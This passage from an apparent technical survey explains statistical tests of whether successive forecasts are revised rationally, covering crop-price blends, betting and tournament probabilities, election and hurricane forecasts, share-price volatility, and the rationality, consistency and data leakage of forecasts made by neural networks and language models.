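A farmer drawing up a budget in May needs a price for the next twelve months, which fall in two marketing years. Mackereth and Bora combine USDA's forecasts for the two marketing years. In May 2026, for example, USDA forecast a corn price of $4.15 for the current marketing year and $4.40 for the next. Three of the following twelve months fell in the current marketing year and nine in the next, so weighting the forecasts by months gives (3 × 4.15 + 9 × 4.40)/12, or about $4.34.

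Their preferred method chooses the weight that minimises the expected squared gap between the blend and the twelve-month average. Call that average P and the two seasons' averages C (current) and N (next). If C and N are equally variable, the weight on the current season is

w = ½ + [Cov(P, C) − Cov(P, N)] / Var(C − N).

Mackereth and Bora print the formula without the ½. Without it, a current season that coincided exactly with the twelve months would get a weight of one half instead of one. To calculate the covariances, they assume that a share ρ of each month's price deviation carries over to the next month.

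They estimate ρ by regressing twelve-month forecast errors on those from a year earlier, and get values between −0.15 and −0.02. But forecasts made a year apart are affected by different shocks, so their errors should be almost uncorrelated however persistent prices are. Still, the choice of ρ matters little in practice. Raising it to 0.99 increases the average miss for corn from 48.4 to 48.8 cents.

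When ρ is zero, the formula only counts months, so the simple and optimal blends should be nearly identical. Yet the simple blend missed the corn price by 52 cents on average, so most of the gain must come from something else in the construction, perhaps the adjustment for when farmers sell their crops.

The tests cover 2002 to 2024. The table shows the average size of the forecast errors in dollars per bushel, with the futures forecast first and the optimal blend second.

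| Crop | Whole period | Before 2012 | 2012–2019 | After 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Soybeans | 1.02 / 0.90 | 1.24 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 1.19 / 1.24 |
| Wheat | 0.89 / 0.83 | 1.21 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 1.18 |

Mackereth and Bora describe the gains as stable over time, but futures were more accurate for all three crops after 2019, and for wheat from 2012 onwards. Mackereth and Bora also use futures prices in the blend when USDA has no forecast for the next season, which is between December and April for corn and soybeans and between October and April for wheat.

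The Mincer-Zarnowitz slopes for the blend were 0.92 for corn, 0.88 for soybeans and 0.72 for wheat, and the tests rejected efficiency for soybeans and wheat. A slope below one in a regression of outcomes on forecasts means that the forecasts moved too far, though the paper calls this underreaction.

### Does the fixed-event format make revisions persistent?

Rational revisions to a forecast of a fixed event are unpredictable, however many times the forecaster revises. This contradicts another argument by Mackereth and Bora, that some persistence in revisions "can arise mechanically" when forecasters keep revising a forecast of the same season. If they were right, the smoothing in USDA's forecasts might be a by-product of the format.

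Successive forecasts of the same season's price have correlated errors even if USDA uses its information well. If every month brings equally important news, the errors of forecasts made twelve and eleven months before the end of a season share eleven monthly shocks and have a correlation of 0.96. The direction of the next revision, however, is predictable only if USDA uses its information poorly, for example by relying on stale prices.

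Mackereth and Bora tested whether the average size of forecast errors varied with the calendar month. For soybeans, it varied significantly for the simple blend and for futures, but not for the optimal blend. For wheat, there were weak signs of seasonality in the optimal blend and none in the other two. They conclude that the fixed-event format causes much of the seasonal pattern that other researchers have found. However, all the forecasts they compared already looked twelve months ahead. They did not test the original fixed-event forecasts for seasonality, and they did not test revisions at all.

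Converting the forecasts into a blend can create persistence. In the May 2026 example, one twelfth of the weight moves from the $4.15 season to the $4.40 season each month, so the blend rises by about 2 cents a month without any news. In a year when USDA expects the next season's price to be lower, the blend falls each month. A researcher who pooled many years would find that successive changes in the blend were positively correlated, even if all of USDA's forecasts were rational. If USDA did revise too slowly, that would also make changes in the blend persistent, so the original forecasts are a better place to look for smoothing.

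## Probability forecasts and betting odds for single events

Some forecasts give the probability of a single event, such as a home win, a hurricane reaching a town or a candidate winning an election. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a rational probability is the conditional mean of that outcome. As with other rational forecasts, successive probabilities form a martingale, meaning that the expected next probability, given everything known so far, is the current one, so revisions average zero.

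Researchers could use Nordhaus's regression to test whether revisions to a probability are predictable, as they do for price forecasts. Probabilities also let them test whether the revisions are the right size. To judge whether a price forecast moved too much, they would need to know how uncertain the price was, and a forecast of the mean doesn't include that. A probability p also gives the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent, 0.09 at 90 per cent and zero at 0 or 100 per cent.

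### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this into a test. They call p(1 − p) the uncertainty, and the sum of the squared changes in the probability the movement. If the probability goes from p to q, the movement is (q − p)² and the uncertainty falls by p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives

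movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster already knows p, and a rational forecaster's q averages p, so the right-hand side averages zero. This holds for every step, so over the whole sequence expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the event is settled, so total movement must average p(1 − p), where p is now the starting probability. This is the earlier rule that the variance of a forecast error is the sum of the variances of all later revisions, except that here the first forecast also determines what the sum should be.

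Suppose a probability goes from 50 to 70 to 60 to 100 per cent. The changes are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, so the movement is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.21. Uncertainty falls by 0.25, from 0.25 to zero.

The difference of 0.04 is not evidence about the forecaster. If the 60 per cent was right, the event had a 40 per cent chance of not happening, which would have made the path 50, 70, 60, 0, with a movement of 0.41. Two tosses of a fair coin show how the average movement equals the starting uncertainty. The probability of two heads starts at 25 per cent, so the starting uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, with a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 0 or 100, with a movement of 5/16 either way. The two results of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, although no single path has that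 movement.

A single path can count against a forecaster only if the movement is very large. A rational forecaster's movement is never negative and averages 0.25 from a start of 50 per cent, so it can exceed 5 at most one time in 20. In the 2019 working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69, and their numerical work suggests that the true one is about 1.31. A probability swinging between 30 and 70 per cent would need nine swings to pass 1.31.

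A single path of forecasts cannot show that a forecaster moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless a gaffe occurs before the election. If there are 100 days left and the chance of winning is 50 per cent, each day without a gaffe raises the probability by about half a point. A hundred upward revisions in a row, with a total movement of only about 0.003, look like extreme smoothing, but a rational forecaster would publish this path half the time. In the other half, a gaffe sends the probability to zero from somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent, and the movement averages about 0.5.

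Researchers therefore average over many events. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the ordinary test of an average only when total movement in the data is at least 3. With less movement, a sample of campaigns without gaffes could make rational forecasters seem to revise their forecasts too little.

### What too much or too little movement indicates

The formula (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when a probability above 50 per cent tends to fall, or one below 50 per cent tends to rise. Excess movement therefore means that forecasts keep drifting back towards 50 per cent. This happens when forecasters overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew (base-rate neglect). Random noise in the answers has the same effect. Too little movement means that forecasts tend to keep drifting towards 0 or 100 per cent, which happens when forecasters underreact to news or cling to their first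 impression.

Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who receive 20 signals, each 75 per cent reliable. Forecasts moved 27 per cent too much when forecasters gave every signal 25 per cent too much weight, and 27 per cent too little when they gave it 25 per cent too little. The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Base-rate neglect had a much larger effect. When forecasters gave their previous probability 25 per cent too little weight, their forecasts moved 2.4 times as much as they should have, because they kept discounting earlier evidence and later signals then moved the forecasts again.

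In the same simulations, the movement test detected these errors much more often than a test for correlation between successive revisions. With 100 events and signals weighted 15 per cent too low, the movement test rejected rationality 63 per cent of the time and the correlation test 14 per cent. The comparison favours the movement test because Augenblick and Rabin chose errors that pull probabilities towards or away from 50 per cent. They expect a correlation test to do better at detecting a forecaster who overreacts and corrects the mistake in the next forecast.

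The movement test can also detect errors that a calibration check misses. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the events given an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a forecaster hears the 20 signals but remembers only the latest, and so always says 75 or 25 per cent. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they jump back and forth, so their movement averages about 2, eight times the 0.25 expected of rational forecasts that start at 50 per cent.

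The test also misses some errors. The formula is zero whenever p is 50 per cent, so a forecaster who always goes from 50 to 75 per cent, whatever the news, passes on those steps. A forecaster who never looks at some of the evidence also passes, like the one in the invented market who ignored the export figures.

### Forecasters, a baseball model and betting prices

The working paper applies the test to three sets of probabilities.

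| Probabilities | Years | Number of probabilities | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting geopolitical events | 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| The website FanGraphs, during baseball games | 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, during games | 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

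The volunteers' forecasts moved 20 per cent too much, and 64 per cent of the volunteers individually showed excess movement. Those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second, with a correlation of 0.71 among the most active. The organisers paid for participation but not for accuracy, so some of the excess may be noise from careless answers. For noise to explain all of it, though, someone who believed the probability was 50 per cent would often have had to report anything from about 25 to 75 per cent.

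Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament and found that people who updated in small steps were more accurate. Small steps can still be irrational. A rational forecaster who starts at 50 per cent and always moves by 5 points will need 100 moves on average to reach certainty, because each move adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared changes, which must average 0.25. Someone who regularly reaches certainty in ten such moves, all in the right direction, is reacting too slowly.

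FanGraphs estimates a team's chance of winning from the results of similar situations over roughly the previous ten years, and its probabilities moved 7 per cent too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest this may be because baseball has changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90 per cent of the time and now always win, the probability will always rise from 90 to 100 per cent at the end. That step has a movement of 0.01 but reduces uncertainty by 0.09.

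Betfair's prices came closest to passing, and the ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades. This test also assumes that the market price can stand in for a person's belief.

The same idea applies to expected values if researchers also know how uncertain each person was, because the movement in a rational expectation must on average equal the fall in its variance. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make*, tested Americans' expectations of their own wages and found that movement was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this. The test also requires people to forecast the same wage each time, which is harder to ensure than having them forecast the final score of the same game.

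### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and Rabin noticed overreaction early in games and underreaction late in them, despite the near-perfect Betfair average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that this happens because people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far. On this account, people pull their reactions towards a moderate size, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

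They first tested this on 500 people using two decks of cards, where they could calculate the right answer. A computer picked one of the decks at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability of each deck. If 52 per cent of one deck are spades and 48 per cent of the other, a spade makes the first deck 52 per cent likely. With signals this weak, participants reacted as if the evidence were about twice as strong, which would mean answering about 54 per cent. They gave the strongest signals about two thirds of their proper weight, which turns a correct 90 per cent into about 81. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at a correct answer of about 64 per cent. Earlier experiments had found mostly underreaction, but in those that showed people a single card or ball, the correct answer was never below 60 per cent.

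Basketball fans made the same errors when they estimated a team's chance of winning after each basket or miss. They gave first-quarter events, which are weak evidence of the final result, about 1.6 times the weight that past games justified. They gave last-quarter events less than two thirds of the justified weight.

Augenblick and colleagues then compared movement with uncertainty reduction at each stage of some 260,000 games on Betfair. In all five sports, movement was too high early on and fell below uncertainty reduction as the result became clearer. Trading noise always adds movement, so it could explain the early excess but not the late shortfall. The shortfall could arise without bettors misjudging any news, if they are reluctant to pay more than 97 cents for a near-certain dollar. The card experiments don't have this problem, so they make the case that people misjudge news more convincing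 than the market data alone would.

This may help explain why economic forecasters overreact more at longer horizons and for less persistent series, as *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) also reports. Today's figure is weak evidence about a distant or quickly fading quantity and strong evidence about a persistent one, so both patterns fit.

Whether people overreact or underreact depends on the question they are asked as well as on signal strength. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when they judged which underlying state had produced a signal but overreacted when they revised forecasts. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, model people who attend to only part of a problem and predict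 more overreaction in complex settings.

### Storms at several lead times

The US National Hurricane Center repeatedly updates the probability of strong winds at a given place. Earlier evaluation methods judged only one forecast per event. In *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, Regnier (2018) derived properties that the sequence of forecasts should have, whatever method the forecasters use, and applied them to the Center's forecasts.

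Suppose the Center gives a town a 10 per cent chance of a storm five days ahead. If its forecasts are rational, the three-day forecasts that follow must average 10 per cent over many such cases. If they averaged 15 per cent, the town's officials should treat a five-day forecast of 10 per cent as 15 per cent and start preparing sooner. As with prices, this comparison tests only whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

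The properties apply only to fixed-event forecasts, meaning successive forecasts of the same event. They don't apply to the Center's daily forecasts of strong winds two days ahead as a storm approached New York one October. Each of those forecasts was for a different day. The probability went from 6 per cent to 42 per cent, for the day the storm was due, and then to less than 1 per cent.

### Election forecasts

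*Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) applied the theory of options to election forecasts. A candidate's probability of winning is like the price of a contract that pays a dollar if the candidate wins. Taleb argued that greater uncertainty about the vote should push this price towards 50 cents and make it vary less, and that forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election did not follow this pattern.

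Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points, and the change in the lead between now and election day has a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidate's chance of winning is then 84 per cent. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the chance is 69 per cent. If the lead disappears, both forecasts drop to 50 per cent, so the first falls by 34 percentage points and the second by only 19. A model whose probability swings widely in the summer may therefore underestimate how much the race could still change before November.

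Taleb's rule cannot hold for a whole campaign. A probability that starts at 50 per cent must have an average movement of 0.25 by the time the result is known, more than from any other starting point. Greater uncertainty only postpones the movement to the last days and election night. Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, replied that under mild assumptions such forecasts never offer an arbitrage, a set of bets that is certain to make money.

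The 2016 forecasts may have moved more than they should have even if nobody could be certain of making money, but one election is too little evidence to settle this. For example, a forecast that starts at 80 per cent and three times drops to 60 and comes back already has a movement of 0.24, against an expected 0.16 for the entire campaign. Yet under the simple bound, a rational forecaster could reach 0.24 in up to two campaigns out of three.

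The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s model of the 2020 election, accepts that rational probabilities should seldom change much during a campaign, though big events can cause big changes. A harder problem is that published probabilities may not be what the forecasters believe. In the blog post *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts* (2020), a reader recalls that Gelman was not inclined to bet at 99 to 1 on Joe Biden winning the national vote. If the model's odds are more extreme than those its builders would accept, the builders' beliefs could be a martingale even when the published probabilities are not.

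Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, argue that incentives may influence how much uncertainty forecasters express, and that election results cannot correct this because calibration is too hard to check. If a model gives favourites a 99 per cent chance of winning when their true chance is 95 per cent, they will still win 12 elections in a row more than half the time, so the model's overconfidence can go unnoticed for decades.

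### Shiller's limit on the volatility of share prices

The same logic limits how much share prices can vary. If a share's price is the rational forecast of the present value of its future dividends, the price must vary less than that value, because an imperfect rational forecast varies less than the outcome. In 1981 Robert Shiller, and separately Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter, found that share prices varied far more than this allows. But LeRoy (2018), in *Excess Volatility Tests*, notes that the calculation assumes a constant discount rate, as if investors didn't mind risk. If they do mind it, the return they demand for holding shares can change, and prices will change with it. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 at a required return of 5 per cent and about $83 at 6 per cent, so its price can fall without any news about dividends. Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *A New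 Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, cite Eugene Fama's objection that volatility tests can show that required returns vary but not whether they vary rationally.

Risk also distorts probabilities taken from market prices. Suppose the stock market is equally likely to rise or fall, but a dollar is worth twice as much to investors if the market falls. They will pay 67 cents for a contract that pays a dollar after a fall, as if the probability were 67 per cent. The expected movement when the result arrives is 0.278, but the test allows only 0.222, so rational investors appear to overreact by 25 per cent. In the 2023 version of their paper, Augenblick and Lazarus derive a looser limit that allows for such preferences. Movement in the probabilities taken from stock index option prices routinely exceeded it.

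## Forecasts made by language models and neural networks

Researchers who test human forecasters often have only a few dozen outcomes. Computer models can forecast thousands of quantities, as often as a researcher likes, so tests on their revisions should be much more powerful. However, a model's training data may already contain the outcome.

### Why a network's forecasts jump

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that the program's outputs match past data. Forecasting networks often predict many future periods at once, such as sales in each of the next twelve months. A month later the network produces twelve new forecasts, and eleven of them are for months it has already forecast.

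Part of each revision reflects news. The rest is noise, which arises because the network usually computes each set of forecasts afresh, with no constraint keeping the new forecast for December close to the old one. A slightly different stretch of data can therefore produce a noticeably different forecast. Like a forecaster's hunches, this noise makes λ negative in Nordhaus's regression.

In standard training, the network reads a stretch of history and forecasts only from its last date. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) studies a design in which the network reads the series once and forecasts from every date, and training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all of them. If errors at distant dates are unrelated, the variance of these adjustments is inversely proportional to the number of dates.

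They compared the two kinds of training on 16 datasets from forecasting competitions. They measured excess volatility as how far a revision moves away from the outcome. If a forecast goes from 400 to 410 cents and the price ends at 405, the first 5 cents count as improvement and the other 5 as excess. The table's first two columns of figures give the median percentage change from standard training. The last column gives the further change when the newly trained networks also average their forecasts.

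| Type of network | Forecast error, new training | Excess volatility, new training | Excess volatility, further change from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (RNN) | −46.2 | +43.6 | −13.2 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | −49.3 | +75.1 | −13.0 |
| Convolutional | −28.6 | −35.1 | −10.9 |
| Transformer | −24.7 | +11.7 | −10.2 |
| State-space | −6.4 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

The new training made all five model types more accurate but three of them more volatile. A separate step, shown in the last column, reliably reduced volatility by averaging the newest forecast, given a weight of 0.9, with earlier forecasts of the same date. Even with both the new training and the averaging, the recurrent networks were more volatile than with standard training, by 24.5 per cent for the RNN and 52.4 per cent for the LSTM.

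### Less volatile or more rational?

A low volatility score can mean that a network has learned nothing. On one set of yearly series, the standard RNN had an error about as large as the outcomes themselves and almost no excess volatility.

The measure also favours smoothing. In the 400-cent market, the rational forecaster's revisions away from the final price total 7.5 cents on average, because later shocks sometimes reverse earlier ones. The average total is only 2.5 cents for the half-speed forecaster and zero for a forecaster who always says 400.

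Averaging with a weight of 0.9 on the newest forecast uses the same formula as deliberate smoothing. If the network's original forecasts were rational, averaging would give them a λ of 0.1, shrink the typical revision by about 10 per cent, and add squared error equal to only 1 per cent of the variance of one update's news. So a fall of 10 to 13 per cent in volatility, with no visible loss of accuracy, is about what one would see even if the original forecasts contained no noise.

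If the forecasts contain fresh noise, averaging makes them more rational. A weight of 0.9 is best when the variance of the news is about eight times that of the noise, and λ for the original forecasts is then about −0.1. Nordhaus's regression on the original forecasts would therefore show whether averaging removes noise or delays news. Steadier forecasts can be useful either way. Potosnak and colleagues report that averaging in one of Amazon's forecasting systems cut audits of forecast revisions by 75 per cent.

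### Consistency between answers

Language models are neural networks trained on text, and researchers can ask them for probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's answers to related questions were consistent with one another. Researchers can run this test before anyone knows the outcomes.

If a model gives an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite 60 per cent, a trader who could sell it a one-dollar contract on each at those prices would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. The researchers score an inconsistency by the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a market whose prices move as the trader bets. This pair scores 0.01, which they treat as a failure. Probabilities of 89 and 1 per cent also miss a total of 100 by ten points, but they score about 0.057 because errors near certainty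 raise the score more.

One of their ten rules is that a probability must equal the average of its conditional probabilities:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

A model might assign a 40 per cent probability to an interest rate rise, and a probability of recession of 80 per cent if rates rise and 30 per cent if they do not. Its overall probability of recession must then be 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 per cent. If its forecast is 60 per cent instead, the other probabilities imply that the forecast will fall by ten points on average once the central bank decides. Comparing these probabilities therefore detects a predictable revision before it happens.

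OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke this rule in 45 to 47 per cent of cases. More than half the time, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite did not add up to 1.

The researchers then tested whether, among forecasters built on eight models, the more consistent ones were more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B | A) must equal the probability of both events had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the averaging rule, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. For all the rules combined, they were 0.62 and 0.49. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations not far below these, 0.55 and 0.38, so much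 of the link between consistency and accuracy may reflect overall ability.

Forecasts can be consistent with one another without being informative about the outcome. A model that always forecasts 50 per cent, for example, satisfies the averaging rule. Paleka and colleagues also tried enforcing consistency by asking GPT-4o mini several related questions and replacing its answers with the trader's corrected prices. This made the answers more consistent on the enforced rules, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other rules or accuracy.

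### Predictable changes of belief

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested how a model's stated probability changes as it reasons. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and judged how likely it made the answer sound. They then fitted the regression

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + residual.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which is zero for a rational forecaster because the starting belief does not predict the change. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern called belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.10, the gap between two questions that start at 20 and 80 per cent widens by six points on average. The slope does not detect uniform drift, so a model that added five points to every probability would have a slope of zero and an intercept of five points.

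The table shows the slopes per reasoning step when models reasoned step by step without special instructions. All are significant except GPT-4o's for event forecasts.

| Model | Event forecasts | Debates about opinions | Decisions on academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
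| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Of the 54 slopes, which include those from versions with instructions to think critically or to stick to the first opinion, 51 were positive. Asking for critical thinking hardly helped. But when two copies of a model debated future events, none of the 18 slopes was significant and 12 were negative.

Errors by the judging model probably do not explain the positive slopes. If it happens to overestimate a starting belief, the measured change is too low, which pushes the slope down. A more serious alternative explanation is that models' first answers are too close to 50 per cent. If a first answer goes only halfway from 50 per cent to the model's final probability, the slope is positive even if the final answer is excellent.

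Setups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores on event forecasts, which counts against this benign reading. But the comparison includes models instructed to stick to their first opinion, and that instruction could worsen both measures. He and colleagues could not show the same link for decisions on papers.

### Errors and revisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) ran the error-on-revision regression on forecasts by Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model took part in the laboratory experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had run on people. It could not have seen the outcomes in training, because a computer generates each series afresh.

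The slope was −0.456 when nothing carried over from one period to the next and −0.260 when everything did, so the model overreacted most to short-lived changes, as people had. The first slope is close to the worst plausible case. When nothing carries over, the rational forecast never changes, so every revision is a mistake. Even if the forecasts were revised this way, the slope would be only about −0.5, because half the variance of each revision comes from undoing the previous mistake.

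Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left the slopes almost unchanged. An explicit warning about extrapolation moved the second slope closer to zero, to −0.150, but the first only to −0.438. Gao and colleagues then trained the model further on about 30,000 examples of rational forecasts, after which the slopes were between −0.073 and −0.027 and no longer significant. The new test series came from the same six processes as the training examples, so the model may have learned a formula for these processes rather than how to forecast cautiously in general.

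*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that in similar experiments GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational forecasts one period ahead and showed human-like biases only at longer horizons. A rational one-period forecast would give a slope of zero in Gao and colleagues' regression, however bad the earlier forecast was, so the difference in results must come from the models or the way researchers questioned them. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3 to forecast the change from the latest value instead of the next value itself, which may have encouraged it to rely too much on the latest value.

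### News and prior expectations

A Kalman filter is a rule for combining an old forecast with noisy new measurements, weighting each by its accuracy. When every measurement is of the quantity being forecast, the weights sum to one. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) fitted such a rule to 720 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

Each model played either a household forecasting its income or a chief executive forecasting profits. It started with an expected growth rate of 3 per cent, then received news of plus or minus 5 per cent about its own income or firm and about national output. The weights added up to between 1.3 and 2.7 instead of one, and in both roles the models gave more weight to news about their own income or firm than to national news. In most cases, the combined effect of two pieces of news also differed slightly from the sum of their separate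 effects. Wang and Liu conclude that the models are not rational.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples of rational updating with weights of 0.4 on the old forecast, 0.4 on its own news and 0.2 on national news. The table shows some average answers, in per cent.

| Own news, national news | GPT-4o, household | DeepSeek-V3, executive | Trained Qwen2.5, household |
|---|---|---|---|
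| +5, +5 | 7.02 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| −5, −5 | −4.95 | −2.53 | −0.49 |
| +5, −5 | 2.38 | 3.02 | 4.00 |
| −5, +5 | 1.25 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Answers of 6 to 8 look like strong overreaction, because no weighted average of 3, 5 and 5 can exceed 5. But the models may have treated "+5" as a surprise to add to the expected 3 per cent. DeepSeek's answer of 8 is exactly 3 + 5. The trained model's answers are almost exactly 3 + 0.4 × own news + 0.2 × national news, which is a rational rule if the news figures are surprises, since weights on surprises need not add up to one.

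The weight on the old forecast is also poorly measured, because that forecast was 3 per cent in every trial. The regression can only estimate the weight by dividing the average answer by 3. For GPT-4o as a household, the four answers average 1.43, which gives the published weight of 0.48 regardless of how the model used its old forecast. A clearer experiment would vary the starting expectation and specify whether each figure is a surprise or a measurement.

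### Outcomes the model already knows

To test forecasts of real events, researchers often ask a model to forecast from a past date. If its training data extend past the date of the outcome, it may have memorized the answer. In the 400-cent market, suppose a model's month-1 forecast is halfway between the rational forecast and the final price because it has partly memorized that price. Its mean squared error is 50, compared with 200 for the rational forecast, and its Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 1.33, so it looks both very accurate and slow to react. A model that has memorized the price perfectly passes every test.

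Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the same arithmetic for probabilities, where half the leaked information gives 75 per cent of the full gain in accuracy. They also show that the usual check, comparing accuracy before and after the end of a model's training data, is unreliable. Four of five leading models appeared to have leaked outcomes even when all the events happened after their training ended, because the models knew more about the months just after training than about later ones.

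To test better methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes of events. The copy that saw the outcomes had a larger advantage when more documents stated them. The covariance between forecasts and errors, which is positive for the half-remembering model above, revealed the leak only after they corrected the probabilities for overconfidence, which lowers the covariance, and compared the two copies.

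They then looked for a sudden drop in accuracy at the date when each model's training data end. They found one for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over earlier OpenAI models' real-time forecasts fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale in December 2025. That estimate uses only 60 questions from before the date, and when they compared GPT-5.5 with other companies' models, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. They found no significant drop for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Kimi-K2.6, but their tests could not have detected leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

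Telling a model to ignore later information does not solve the problem. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 real American economic statistics for 80 quarters and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One version gave the true date, such as May 2005, and the other gave February 2030. Both told the model to ignore anything it knew from after a cutoff three years before the true date. A model that obeyed should have given the same spread of forecasts in both versions, but none of the three did. The models might have reacted to the date for some harmless reason, though their forecasts changed much less when the researchers replaced one future date with another.

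The choice of questions can also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Later news mentions the company less, so researchers who write questions from that news will ask about it less often than forecasters would have been asked at the time. Search engines restricted to earlier dates can still return pages that reveal later events.

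The surest remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcome exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) did this for 16 American economic indicators, comparing four models' last forecasts before each official release with the consensus of professional forecasters. On inflation, GPT-5 matched the consensus and the other three models did worse. But a monthly indicator has only twelve outcomes a year, so live tests are limited by small samples, as research on human forecasters is.
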